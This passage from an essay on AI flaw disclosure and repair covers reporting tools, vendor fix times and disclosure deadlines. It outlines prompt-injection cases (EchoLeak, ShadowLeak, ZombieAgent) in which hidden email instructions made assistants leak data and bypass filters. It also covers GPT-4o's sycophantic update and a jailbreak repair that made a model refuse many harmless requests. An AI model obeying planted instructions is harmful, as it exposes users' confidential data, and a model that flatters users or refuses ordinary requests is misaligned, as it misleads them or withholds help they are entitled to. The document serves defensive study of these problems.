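Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI so that someone who found a flaw could write one report and send it to everyone concerned. They first showed prototypes to 49 experts from 32 organisations, including developers, coordinators, bounty companies and universities. The experts disagreed about how long the form should be. Finders wanted it short so that people would finish it, while those who receive reports wanted enough detail to reproduce the problem.

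The final version has six required fields and up to 30 in all, but shows only those relevant to the case. A finder starts by saying whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether somebody with bad intentions could use it. The two answers produce four types of report:

| | Could be used with bad intent | Not a matter of bad intent |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm has happened** | Security incident | Real-world incident |
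| **No harm yet** | Vulnerability | Hazard |

A chatbot's tendency to invent laws would be a hazard, and would become a real-world incident once a lawyer filed an invented precedent in court. A third question is whether the flaw involves child sexual abuse material. Possessing such material can be a crime even for someone who only wants to report it, so FLARE-AI blocks the normal submission and directs the finder to the proper authorities.

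In other cases the finder goes through these steps:

1. They name the product and model, describe the flaw and add any evidence.
2. FLARE-AI turns the answers into a file that other organisations' software can read.
3. The finder can download the file and stop there, without giving it to anyone.
4. If they want to send it, FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the model and type of flaw. They choose from dozens of developers, coordinators and databases.
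5. FLARE-AI sends the report by email or directly into the recipients' systems.

FLARE-AI does not keep a central copy of flaw reports. Longpre and colleagues chose this design partly because a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. The design reduces that danger, but each recipient still holds a copy and has to protect it. It also means nobody can check in one place whether twenty people have reported the same flaw.

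Several organisations have committed to receiving reports through FLARE-AI, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google contributed to its design. So far, it has been tested only in sessions where security researchers used early versions to report flaws they had already found. These sessions helped remove confusing wording, but they could not show whether more people will report flaws, vendors will sort reports faster or more flaws will be fixed. Easier reporting could even slow vendors down. Some of the researchers warned that near-identical reports could flood the system, and the 2024 reviewers had trouble keeping up with 200 reports. FLARE-AI also cannot require recipients to reply.

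### Who decides when the vendor says no

A finder whose report a software vendor rejects can publish it and let other experts judge. Cattell and colleagues argued in 2024 that this works badly for AI, because a misleading selection of outputs can make a sound model look biased, and a vendor can dismiss a real bias by citing data that nobody else may see. They proposed a procedure called coordinated flaw disclosure:

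1. The vendor publishes a document that describes what the whole system is for, how well it should perform and which problems it does not intend to fix.
2. A finder submits examples and explains how they conflict with the document.
3. The vendor checks the evidence, then accepts the report, asks for more data or rejects it.
4. After a rejection, the finder can appeal to an independent panel. The panel may look at the vendor's confidential data and can overrule the vendor.
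5. If the report succeeds, the examples go into an automatic test that the vendor repeats on later versions, in case the flaw comes back.

The proposal also addresses vendors who avoid criticism by promising very little. Once enough people use a model for some purpose, that purpose would count as part of what the model is for, even if the vendor never listed it. Legal research with a general chatbot might qualify. Cattell and colleagues do not say how many users would be enough or what would make a vendor obey the panel. They assume vendors will take part because it is in their interest to hear about flaws before attackers exploit them.

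Longpre and many of the researchers who later worked on FLARE-AI made a broader proposal in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They argued that a company's own staff and contractors cannot find every flaw in a product with so many uses. They called for standard reports with rules of conduct for researchers, broad disclosure programmes with a safe harbour, and a shared system for sending reports to everyone affected.

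Vendors have adopted these ideas unevenly. FLARE-AI provides the standard report and a way to distribute it, though not yet at scale. OpenAI's safety bounty and a similar Google programme covering abuse accept reports of some flaws that are not security vulnerabilities, but OpenAI still excludes ordinary jailbreaks. Many policies now include a safe harbour, usually for security research.

The appeal panel has made the least progress. The organisers of the OLMo test tried one, and HackerOne and Bugcrowd already mediate disputes over bounties. But no large AI developer appears to have let outsiders overrule it on whether a flaw is real. Under its current rules, Anthropic decides that question at its "sole discretion". No large developer seems to have promised finders that it will retest their examples on each new version either, which is the step that might have caught the jailbreak Anthropic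 had marked "resolved".

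## What the cases share, and how fixing an AI product differs

People who report a flaw in an AI product seldom learn whether the vendor fixed it, and the same was true after most of the organised tests since 2017. The table compares the public events with two tests that were closed to outsiders, and its last column contains the least information.

| Event | Target | In use? | Vendor's consent | Testers' access | Who got the findings, and when the public could see them | Known fixes |
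|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting Village, 2017–2019 | Mostly second-hand voting machines and pollbooks | Mostly | No | Full physical access, no source code | Everyone, in public reports that left out some attack details | ES&S would not say whether it had fixed the M650 |
| Georgia court case, 2020–2021 | Dominion ImageCast X | Yes | No, a court allowed the test | A machine with its passwords and access cards | The court, then Dominion and CISA; the public after almost two years | Certified in March 2023, but Georgia had not installed it by October 2026 |
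| Research Forum, 2023 | New equipment from three vendors | Not yet | Yes | A day and a half, with some administrator credentials | The vendors; ES&S and Hart asked for at least 90 and 120 days of silence | IT-ISAC gave no figure for flaws fixed |
| Generative Red Team, 2023 | Models from eight developers | Some were research models | Yes | 50 minutes each, with the model's name hidden | Organisers and developers; the public saw anonymous results in 2024 | No developer seems to have linked a change to the event |
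| Generative Red Team, 2024 | OLMo and its filter, WildGuard | Publicly available | Yes | Two days, with a model card | Reviewers acting as the vendor; organisers promised immediate publication | New warnings and figures in the model card |
| Puerto Rico, 2025 | A Dominion voting system | Yes | No vendor supervision | A copy, studied for about six weeks | Federal officials; the full report was still unpublished in August 2026 | Patches for some flaws already existed |
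| Pwn2Own's AI categories, 2025–2026 | Coding agents, databases and other AI software | Yes | Not stated | Often weeks of preparation | The vendor after each demonstration; the public after a set period | Trend Micro gave no dates |

### Who was responsible for the repair?

Organisers put most of their effort into finding flaws, with rules for choosing testers, lists of challenges, scales of prize money and judges. Their plans for repair rarely went further than passing the reports on. Georgia's is the only case in the table where an outsider can follow a set of flaws by date from the first report to a certified fix, and those dates are public because of a lawsuit.

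Feffer and colleagues list questions for anyone planning an AI red-teaming exercise, including who is in charge of repairs and how somebody will check that they work. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that an organisation has to track the problems found, repair them in order of risk and check that the repairs cause no new ones, and that without this the exercise is "merely a performative" one.

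That criticism is too harsh on the Voting Village. Its organisers had no power over vendors, and their advice to use paper ballots and audits gave officials a way to protect the count without waiting for a repair. The criticism fits the 2023 AI event better, because the developers cooperated with the organisers.

Vendors took part in both the Forum and the 2023 AI event, but the public could not tell which results belonged to which vendor. The OLMo test was the exception, probably because Ai2 had less to lose than a company selling a chatbot.

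The way reports are submitted may also affect how many flaws get fixed. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI's effect on vulnerability research, compared programmes that report flaws in ordinary software. Outside maintainers fixed between 58% and 94% of the flaws when finders selected and checked their reports before sending them, but only between 5% and 26% when finders sent reports in bulk. The programmes differed in their targets and in how serious the flaws were, so sorting may not explain the whole gap. Still, a crowd of 2,000 visitors will produce something close to bulk reporting unless organisers find people to sort the reports, as they did in 2024.

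### Where the voting-machine comparison breaks down

Once a county sells a voting machine, the vendor cannot change it or decide who opens it, which is why Village participants could find the M650's 2007 flaw again in 2018. Most commercial AI products run on the vendor's computers, and customers only send requests to them. The vendor can change such a product overnight, retire it, or close a tester's account.

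This limits what outsiders can prove. Someone who wants to show that a chatbot had a flaw last spring may have no copy of that version to test. When the security company Tenable published seven weaknesses in ChatGPT in November 2025, its researchers had done most of the work on ChatGPT 4o, and OpenAI had since launched ChatGPT 5. According to Tenable's *HackedGPT*, several of the attacks worked on both. The researchers could compare the two because OpenAI had chosen to keep offering the older model.

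Hosting also has a large advantage for customers, who don't have to install fixes themselves. For ordinary software, Lbath and colleagues cite research in which a patch could take more than six months to reach 90% of a company's computers. They also cite a Verizon finding that in 2025 organisations had fully dealt with only 26% of the vulnerabilities that attackers were known to be using. A hosted product avoids that delay and needs no certification. An AI vendor therefore has fewer excuses than ES&S had for fixing flaws slowly, though outsiders are less able to notice if it does.

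Some AI software is closer to a voting machine. Ollama, one of the Pwn2Own targets, runs on the user's own computer, so testers can keep an old version and users stay exposed until they update.

### Published weights

The closest AI equivalent of a second-hand voting machine is a model with published weights, such as OLMo. Weights are the numbers a model learns during training, and anyone who has them and a powerful enough computer can run the model without the developer's involvement. The developer cannot ban a tester who has a copy, and the tester can test exactly the same version again years later.

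Researchers who have a model's weights can test repairs as well as flaws. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) used eight models with available weights to build a test of methods that correct a model by changing its internal signals while it runs. Customers of a hosted chatbot cannot access those signals.

The drawback is that nobody can recall a released copy. A developer that finds a flaw can publish a corrected version and ask people to switch, but anyone who prefers the flawed one can keep it. Companies that have built products on the old version may not hear about the new one. People can also remove guardrails themselves. Canesse and colleagues describe earlier research that identified the internal signals behind a model's refusals, and note that weakening those signals can make it refuse fewer harmful requests.

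Being able to recall a model matters more as these models become more capable. In 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, to selected partners. Four months after those partners got access, another developer released GLM 5.3 with published weights. Lbath and colleagues report a comparison by Anthropic in which GLM 5.3 built complete working attacks in 12% of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview did so in 14%. Anthropic can still switch off access to Mythos Preview, but GLM 5.3's developer can't withdraw the copies on other people's computers. People can also go on copying a model indefinitely, whereas old M650s will eventually wear out or run short.

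### Four ways to repair an AI product

A vendor can change a filter or its standing instructions, patch the ordinary software around the model, retrain the model, or withdraw a feature. (Changing the documentation, as Ai2 did, warns people but leaves the product as it was.)

Changing a filter or an instruction is usually quickest because the vendor does not have to change the model. On a hosted product, the update can reach everyone as soon as it is on the servers. But filters tend to catch only what their designers thought of, and instructions work only if the model follows them. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 attempts against nine sets of defences by an automated attacker that learned from its failures. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that held was a separate program that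 checked each answer before the user saw it, and it let nothing through in 15,000 attempts. However, the attacker was trying to extract secrets that the researchers had planted, and a program can check for a known secret fairly easily. A filter for dangerous advice would probably do worse, because it has to judge what an answer means.

A software patch fixes mistakes in the code around the model, and these mistakes are very common. Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, examined 2,888 vulnerabilities recorded for 230 open-source AI components and could confirm that the attack depended on something the model did in only 41 cases. Vendors have long experience of fixing mistakes in ordinary code. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) found that developers of the software packages AI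 projects rely on had fixed 68.9% of vulnerabilities before disclosure and another 28% afterwards, a median of 25 days after disclosure. That figure excludes any time between the first private report and disclosure, and users still had to install the new version.

The 41 vulnerabilities that involved the model were harder to repair. Ma and colleagues tried 20 combinations of automated repair tools and models, and 16 fixed none of these flaws in at least one category. Many failed patches passed either the security tests or the tests of whether the software still worked, but not both. Experienced engineers might do better than the tools.

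Retraining can change behaviour that no filter covers, but it takes more work, because the vendor must collect examples, retrain the model and test it again. However, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), about Google's model, warns that a model trained on attacks that beat its predecessor may still fall for new ones, even in the same situation. Google responded by training on a much wider variety of attacks.

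Vendors also combine methods. In December 2025, OpenAI described an update to the agent in its Atlas browser that included both a newly trained model and stronger safeguards around it. OpenAI's own automated testing had found a new class of prompt injection. But the company also wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Fortune (2025) reported.

*Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) proposes one lighter alternative to retraining the whole model, which is to put a small trained component in front of each input to steer the model away from toxic, biased or harmful output. The component adds only 0.003% to the model's size and is meant for use between major releases. The paper leaves open how it would hold up against determined attackers.

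Withdrawing an update can be the fastest fix if the vendor has kept a working earlier version. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users, feed their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began withdrawing it on 28 April. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users had the previous version back overnight and that paying users were due to get it later on 29 April. OpenAI could act within days because it did not have to develop a new fix. Withdrawing a feature that customers depend on would be a harder decision.

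The GPT-4o episode also shows how a change meant as an improvement can cause a new failure. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to users' immediate thumbs-up ratings during training.

### What a repair can break

A vendor that blocks a jailbreak can easily block harmless requests along with it. If a model has given instructions for making a weapon, a crude fix might make it refuse any question that mentions weapons, including one from a history student.

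Canesse and colleagues measured this for methods that alter a model's internal signals. They started with 50 successful jailbreaks for each model. For each jailbreak, they generated 19 harmful variants, such as paraphrases and translations, and ten harmless requests with similar wording or structure. A good repair should make the model refuse the original and all its variants but still answer the harmless requests.

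One method, tried on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, had these results:

| | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 31.2% | 81.5% |
| Similar harmless requests answered | 97.1% | 70.8% |
| Score on a general knowledge test | 68.28% | 68.21% |

Almost one in five harmful requests still got past the repair. The repair also made the model refuse about 29% of the harmless requests, up from about 3%. A vendor that checked only the general knowledge score would have seen almost no change. In the worst case, a different method on a small Google model cut the share of harmless requests answered from 98.8% to 28.4%.

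Other combinations did much better. On a small Qwen model, one method raised refusals of harmful requests from 40.1% to 92.5%, and the model still answered 94.2% of the harmless ones, though its general knowledge score fell by almost five points. Canesse and colleagues tested mainly small models and one family of methods, so the figures do not show how often a commercial vendor's repairs go wrong. They are still a good reason to test a repair on harmless requests close to the flaw. An outsider who retries only the original jailbreak would miss both problems.

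### EchoLeak: five months and two attempts

The best-documented repair of a commercial AI product is that of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's work emails and files. After spending about three months working out how it operated, researchers at the security company Aim Security found in January 2025 that an outsider could steal data by emailing hidden instructions to an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it could read the email, follow the instructions and put confidential information into a web address that led to the attacker. The employee did not have to click on anything. Aim called the flaw EchoLeak.

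Microsoft already had defences against this. One filter looked for hidden instructions and another removed web links from Copilot's answers, but Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, explain that Aim found a way around each of them. The repair then went as follows:

1. **January 2025.** Aim reported the flaw privately to Microsoft.
2. **April.** Microsoft tried a first fix.
3. **May.** Microsoft found further security problems connected with the flaw. Reddy and Gujral date the full fix, which Microsoft made on its own servers, to the same month.
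4. **11 June.** Microsoft published an advisory and Aim published its research.

Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss said the repair took five months, which he called "on the (very) high side". In *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), he said this was partly because the flaw was so new that it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain it to them. The time from January to the fix in May is slightly shorter, and the exact days are not public.

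Customers did not have to do anything, and Microsoft said none had been affected. The public vulnerability record on GCVE (2025) also lists no known exploitation. Coordinated disclosure worked as intended here. But during those months customers could not have known that a stranger's email might expose their files, and they had no update to install or refuse.

### ShadowLeak and the fix that did not last

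On 18 June 2025, a week after Aim published, the security company Radware told OpenAI about a similar flaw in Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that carries out long research tasks and can read a user's Gmail if the user connects it. Hidden text in an email could make Deep Research send the contents of the inbox to an attacker. ThaiCERT's *"ShadowLeak" Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025) dates OpenAI's patch to early August, about seven weeks after the report. Radware says OpenAI told it about the fix on 3 September.

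OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from altering web addresses, because the attack had used altered addresses to carry the stolen data. Zvika Babo, a researcher at Radware, then found that an attacker could get around this fix by supplying a set of ready-made addresses that ChatGPT could use unaltered. He reported the new attack, ZombieAgent, in September. OpenAI fixed it in mid-December and Radware published it on 8 January 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*.

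This could count as two flaws, one fixed in about seven weeks and the other in about three months. It could also count as one weakness that took OpenAI six months to deal with, since in both attacks ChatGPT treated text in a stranger's email as an instruction. The first repair blocked one way of getting the data out but left that underlying problem in place. Gruss made the same point about AI agents generally, and thought a lasting solution would need a new design that keeps trusted instructions apart from untrusted data.

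### Have AI vendors been faster?

In the cases with public dates, AI vendors fixed flaws faster than voting-machine vendors. Dominion's fix for the ImageCast X took about 15 months to reach certification, and Georgia had still not installed it in October 2026. Microsoft and OpenAI took between seven weeks and about five months to get their fixes to every customer.

Compared with vendors of ordinary software, they do not look especially fast.

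| Case or group | Time from report to fix |
|---|---|
| React flaw, 2025 | 2 days to write, 4 to release |
| Google's Chrome browser, outside reports, 2026 | Median of 36 to 45 days |
| ShadowLeak, 2025 | About 7 weeks |
| ZombieAgent, 2025 | About 3 months |
| Zero Day Initiative reports to many vendors, 2016–2026 | Yearly medians of 96 to 119 days |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | 4 to 5 months |

The figures for Chrome and the Zero Day Initiative, the bug bounty programme behind Pwn2Own, come from Lbath and colleagues. Vendors may work towards the programme's 120-day deadline. Because Microsoft and OpenAI host their products, they avoided the months that customers would have needed to install a fix, but hosting did not make the fix much quicker to produce. The GPT-4o withdrawal took only days, but it is not really comparable because OpenAI was undoing its own recent change.

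Three flaws at two companies are a very small, non-random sample. Aim and Radware sell security services and had good reason to publicise striking attacks. Aim also waited for a complete fix before publishing. If finders generally do the same, the record will omit flaws that vendors never repair, and the published times will look too short. The record also lacks quick repairs of dull flaws, because few people write about them, so the average published time could be too short or too long. The Zero Day Initiative's medians also leave out unfixed flaws, but Lbath and colleagues drew them from a sample of 1,417 advisories.

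Tenable's research is a useful exception because it was published while some of the flaws were still open. Tenable had reported all seven to OpenAI and worked with the company on fixing some of them. The article does not include the dates of those reports, so it adds no repair time to the table. A fuller count would need the vendors' records.

EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent also all let attackers steal data, a kind of flaw that vendors readily accept as a security vulnerability. No comparable set of dates seems to exist for jailbreaks, invented facts or biased answers.

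## When to publish, and who should hold details of an unfixed flaw

Aim Security kept EchoLeak secret for the four or five months that Microsoft took to fix it. Several large security teams would have published sooner, and some are now shortening their deadlines because AI has made vulnerabilities easier to find.

### How long finders wait

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets publication 45 days after CERT/CC first tries to contact the vendor, whether or not a patch exists, so a company cannot gain time by ignoring the message. CERT/CC will negotiate the date, and it allows longer for flaws that require changes to a technical standard. It does not use a 30-day limit because 45 days is already hard for a large organisation to meet and a shorter period "won't realistically help the problem".

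Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, no longer makes publication depend on whether the vendor has fixed the flaw. Under its *90+30 policy*, which applied until November 2026, vendors had 90 days to release a patch, and those that met the deadline got another 30 days for users to install it. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that Project Zero would instead publish 90 days after the report, with the period falling to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Project Zero made the change because agreeing on what counted as fixed could take several rounds of messages. ES&S and Hart left "fixed" undefined in their policies, and a set date avoids the need to define it.

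Anthropic also looks for vulnerabilities in other organisations' software. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the company's usual 90-day disclosure timeline, starting in January 2027.

| Who sets the rule | Deadline | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Publishes after 45 days | Sooner if attackers are using the flaw, later if the fix needs a change to a standard |
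| Project Zero | Publishes after 90 days, falling to 60 and then 30 | Sooner if attackers are using the flaw, and rare extensions |
| Anthropic, as a finder | From 2027, publishes serious flaws after 30 days and others after 45 | Seven days if attackers are using the flaw, longer for software that is hard to update |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Vendor warns authorities within 24 hours, with no fixed date for publishing details | Covers only flaws that attackers are already using, and severe incidents |

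AI vendors would have struggled to meet the shorter deadlines. Of the three OpenAI and Microsoft repairs with public dates, only the ShadowLeak fix took much less than 90 days. Voting-machine vendors would find the deadlines even harder to meet because of certification, which is why the SECURE IT Act would have allowed 180 days. All three finders' deadlines at least limit how long researchers stay silent, whereas Forum researchers could be asked to stay silent past 120 days if no patch existed.

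Anthropic holds other vendors to a stricter rule than it accepts for itself. It gives them 30 days to fix a serious flaw, but someone who finds a vulnerability in Anthropic's own systems must wait for its written confirmation before publishing, with no deadline for Anthropic to give it. Anthropic also hasn't always kept to its own deadlines for flaws it reports to others. In November it admitted that some serious flaws it had reported more than 90 days earlier were still unpublished, and it gave the people responsible for the software another 30 days.

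The EU law mainly requires manufacturers to report to authorities. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to follow the 24-hour warning with a full notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. Springlex's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers* (2024), an unofficial copy of the law, lists the recipients as a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Manufacturers must also tell users "without undue delay", according to The Art of Service's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*.

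The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that the duty also applies to old products, even those the manufacturer no longer supports. A company in ES&S's position could not avoid it by saying that it had stopped making the M650. But the duty starts only when the manufacturer learns of an attack, so it would not have applied to the flaws in the M650, the ImageCast X or Copilot, which nobody is known to have exploited.

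### Do deadlines make vendors faster?

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues, 2010) compared how quickly vendors patched flaws before and after the flaws became public. Disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, a vendor with a 1% chance each day of patching a secret flaw has an even chance of patching it within about 69 days. If disclosure raises the daily chance to 2.5%, that falls to about 27 days.

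The study covered ordinary software, and its data are more than 15 years old. People who found flaws may also have been quicker to publish the kinds that vendors would have fixed quickly anyway, in which case publicity explains only part of the difference.

Project Zero's own figures also suggest that deadlines speed up fixes. For more than ten years before the team existed, its researchers had let vendors set the publication date. Many fixes took over six months and some never came. With deadlines, vendors fixed 95.5% of 2,131 vulnerabilities in time, according to Project Zero (2019), whose figures run to July 2025. After Project Zero began offering a 14-day extension in early 2015, vendors missed the 90-day deadline 298 times, but in 238 of those cases they finished within the extension. That suggests many of them were working towards the deadline.

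However, there is no comparison group, and some of the gain may have come from vendors delaying work on other finders' reports. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors put its reports ahead of those without a deadline. Before the 2026 change, vendors also warned that a very short deadline could push a minor flaw ahead of a serious one, and that companies unable to meet it might stop trying.

A deadline also cannot speed up work that somebody else has to do. Georgia had still not installed Dominion's fix more than three years after the court released Halderman's report.

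### Does publishing an unfixed flaw help attackers?

Project Zero has argued that publishing a few unfixed flaws makes little difference to attackers. Its reports usually describe only one of several vulnerabilities that an attacker would need to combine, and anyone skilled enough to do the rest could probably find another way in.

This was a reasonable argument for the flaws that Project Zero studied, but AI has weakened it by making attacks easier to build. Project Zero is shortening its deadline in stages because vendors feared that an immediate cut would expose users while companies were still improving how they fix flaws.

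The argument hardly applies to jailbreaks, because the prompt is often the whole attack and anyone who can copy text can use it. Someone who finds a jailbreak can report, for example, that a guardrail fails in 30 of 100 attempts without publishing any of the prompts.

When a vendor says it will not fix a reported flaw, Project Zero publishes the details, reasoning that a flaw the vendor does not consider a security problem needs no secrecy. The rule is useful, but under it a finder could publish a jailbreak at once if an AI vendor called it expected behaviour. That would be too soon for a jailbreak that produces working instructions for a weapon.

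### How likely is someone else to find it?

Waiting is safer if nobody else is likely to find the flaw. If *r* is the chance that someone else finds it within a year, and *t* is the number of days that the finder and vendor keep it secret, the chance *P* of another discovery in that time is:

P = 1 − (1 − r)^(t/365)

The term 1 − r is the chance that a year passes without another discovery. Raising it to the power t/365 gives the chance for t days.

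Two studies from 2017 give very different values for *r*. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, written for the research organisation RAND, Ablon and Bogart examined more than 200 secret vulnerabilities and the attacks built on them. They estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7% in a year. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris looked at more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in widely used software, including the Chrome and Firefox browsers, and found that 15% to 20% were rediscovered within a year.

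The table uses both estimates. The last column assumes a rate of 50%, purely as an illustration of faster discovery.

| Days or years of secrecy | r = 5.7% | r = 20% | r = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.5% | 1.8% | 5.5% |
| 45 days | 0.7% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| 90 days | 1.4% | 5.4% | 15.7% |
| 2 years | 11% | 36% | 75% |
| 10 years | 44% | 89% | 99.9% |

On either 2017 estimate, the risk is small over 90 days but large over ten years, so giving a vendor three months looks sensible. The Georgia court kept Halderman's report sealed for about two years.

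The two studies' results probably differ because they counted different things. RAND examined vulnerabilities that specialists had chosen to keep for attacks, while Herr and colleagues counted repeat discoveries in popular products that many people were searching. Neither study could count discoveries by attackers who told nobody, so both figures may be too low.

The formula makes several assumptions, and some of them are doubtful:

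- **The chance of discovery stays the same over time.** Herr and colleagues' figures for Android suggest otherwise. Others had found about 20% of those vulnerabilities again within 90 days, but only slightly more than 21% within 120. If that pattern is common, the first three months are much riskier than the table indicates.
- **Nobody else knew at the start.** If an attacker already has the flaw, every day of waiting is dangerous.
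- **Every flaw is equally easy to find.** A simple jailbreak in a chatbot with millions of users could have a yearly rate close to 100%, though nobody seems to have measured it.
- **Another discovery is the only way the secret gets out.** The formula leaves out leaks. It also counts a second honest researcher in the same way as a criminal.

### What AI does to the calculation

AI raises *r* because more people can search the same software with similar tools. Silvanovich writes that Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it used to find a few a year. Anthropic reports seeing more rediscovery as models improve and gives this as a reason for its shorter deadlines. Neither organisation has published a new rediscovery rate.

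The formula can be used to check how far a shorter deadline helps. If the pace of discovery tripled, a yearly rate of 20% would rise to about 49%, but cutting the wait from 90 days to 30 would keep the risk during the wait exactly the same. If the pace rose tenfold, the yearly rate would be 89%, and the risk during even a 30-day wait would be 17%.

Some people who handle reports think secrecy is already nearly pointless. In a message quoted by Tarreau (2026) on a security mailing list, Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates reports for large open-source projects, said he was "sorely tempted" to assume that others could easily find any vulnerability found with a language model, and to stop keeping such reports private. In a follow-up, Stanley (2026) explained that his projects already had a 90-day limit but that their processes were "bursting at the seams".

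His complaint also shows why shorter deadlines are difficult. AI helps people write fixes as well as find flaws, and Anthropic promises to include a suggested patch or temporary protection with its reports where it can. But somebody still has to check each fix, and a volunteer with fifty new reports may need more time for each report.

Project Zero's Silvanovich argues that AI now lets attackers work out a vulnerability from its patch almost immediately, so waiting another 30 days to publish details gives users a false sense of security. Anthropic still plans to wait 30 days after a patch. Silvanovich is probably right about skilled attackers, but the delay may still stop some less capable ones. The disagreement matters less for a hosted AI product, because the vendor does not distribute the patch.

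### Who should hold the details?

Six kinds of people or organisations might know about a flaw before the public does.

| Holder | What it can do | Conflict of interest | Risk of a leak | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Write the fix or withdraw the feature | Cost and bad publicity | Moderate | Weak if nobody else knows |
| Finder | Retest and publish | Prizes, reputation or sales | Low for one careful person | Mainly reputation |
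| Event organiser | Put finders in touch with vendors | Wants publicity and vendors' cooperation | High if visitors watched the attack | Few formal duties |
| Independent coordinator | Reach several vendors and set one date | May depend on sponsors | Moderate, as it stores many flaws | Published policy |
| Government agency | Warn officials and essential services | May want to use the flaw or the findings | Moderate to high, as it stores many flaws | Courts and legislators, if they find out |
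| Affected customers | Take precautions or stop using the product | Few | Very high if there are thousands | Very little |

The vendor needs the details because nobody else can repair a hosted product, but others should hold them too. ES&S's silence about the M650 shows how little outsiders can learn when a vendor won't answer.

Each extra holder adds some risk of a leak. If ten organisations hold the details and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is almost 10%. That is more than the 5.4% risk of rediscovery over 90 days at the higher 2017 estimate. The details should therefore go only to organisations that can do something useful with them.

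CERT/CC and Project Zero differ on who should see the details of a flaw before publication. CERT/CC may share a report with anyone it trusts who can contribute to a solution, including other vendors, outside experts, its own sponsors and essential services that it thinks are at risk. Project Zero by default refuses requests for early details from affected organisations. It has seen such sharing lead to leaks, slower patches and arguments about who should be included. Project Zero's approach is better when one company can fix the flaw alone. CERT/CC's makes more sense for a weakness in a model that many companies have built into their products, because each may have to add its own protection.

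Event organisers are usually poorly placed to hold details of an unfixed flaw for long. The AI Village assembled its 2024 review team for a weekend, and volunteers leave when an event ends. Organisers can send reports to the vendor and a coordinator before the event closes, and keep only what they need for a public list of dates and outcomes.

#### Government agencies

Governments can reach people whom a flaw's finder cannot, such as power station operators. They can also have their own reasons to keep the flaw secret. One former official feared this when political appointees asked CISA to hack a voting machine.

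The US government's role has grown since then. An executive order of June 2026 created Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that collects reports of AI-discovered vulnerabilities, checks them, removes duplicates and helps distribute fixes. Participation is voluntary. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, lists the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War as Gold Eagle's managers. The order, as quoted by the law firm Paul Hastings, also gives the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) a consulting role. The NSA defends government systems but also spies on foreign ones, so it can benefit from a flaw that stays unfixed.

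The White House (2026) announced in July that Gold Eagle had begun taking in vulnerabilities, but did not say who could see them. Wiley advised companies to check how far the law and any contract would keep what they shared confidential. SC Media reported that Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but doesn't order companies to make them. Geller (2026) reported in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts considered the government's promises overblown, but said the programme could help organisations decide what to fix first.

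A large government collection of unfixed flaws is also a target for attackers. The same concern applies to the EU's reporting platform, which *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* (cyberresilienceact.eu) describes as a constantly updated registry of the most dangerous unfixed weaknesses in products across Europe.

#### Coordinators

CERT/CC is the obvious alternative for a US finder, and it is now more separate from the government. CISA had used CERT/CC's reporting platform since 2020 but moved on 17 September 2026 to one it manages itself (Poireault, 2026, *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation*). But CERT/CC still tells sponsors about some flaws in advance, so a finder with reason to keep a report from a particular agency should ask who will receive it.

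Industry has also set up its own coordinator. In June, the Linux Foundation (2026) launched Akrites, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to find and repair vulnerabilities in important open-source software. Its members can supply engineers and computing power that CERT/CC may lack. They would have a conflict of interest if Akrites handled flaws in their own chatbots, though its stated purpose does not cover such flaws.

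For most AI flaws, it is probably best if the vendor and one independent coordinator hold the details and the finder is free to publish on a fixed date. The coordinator can act if the finder loses interest or the vendor threatens legal action. Government agencies and customers should usually get a warning and advice on precautions, but not the method for exploiting the flaw.

### Announcing a flaw without explaining it

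The public can learn that a flaw exists long before anyone publishes how it works. Project Zero began a trial of this approach in July 2025 (Willis, 2025). Within about a week of reporting a vulnerability, the team publishes the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the date its deadline expires. It withholds anything it thinks would materially help someone find the flaw.

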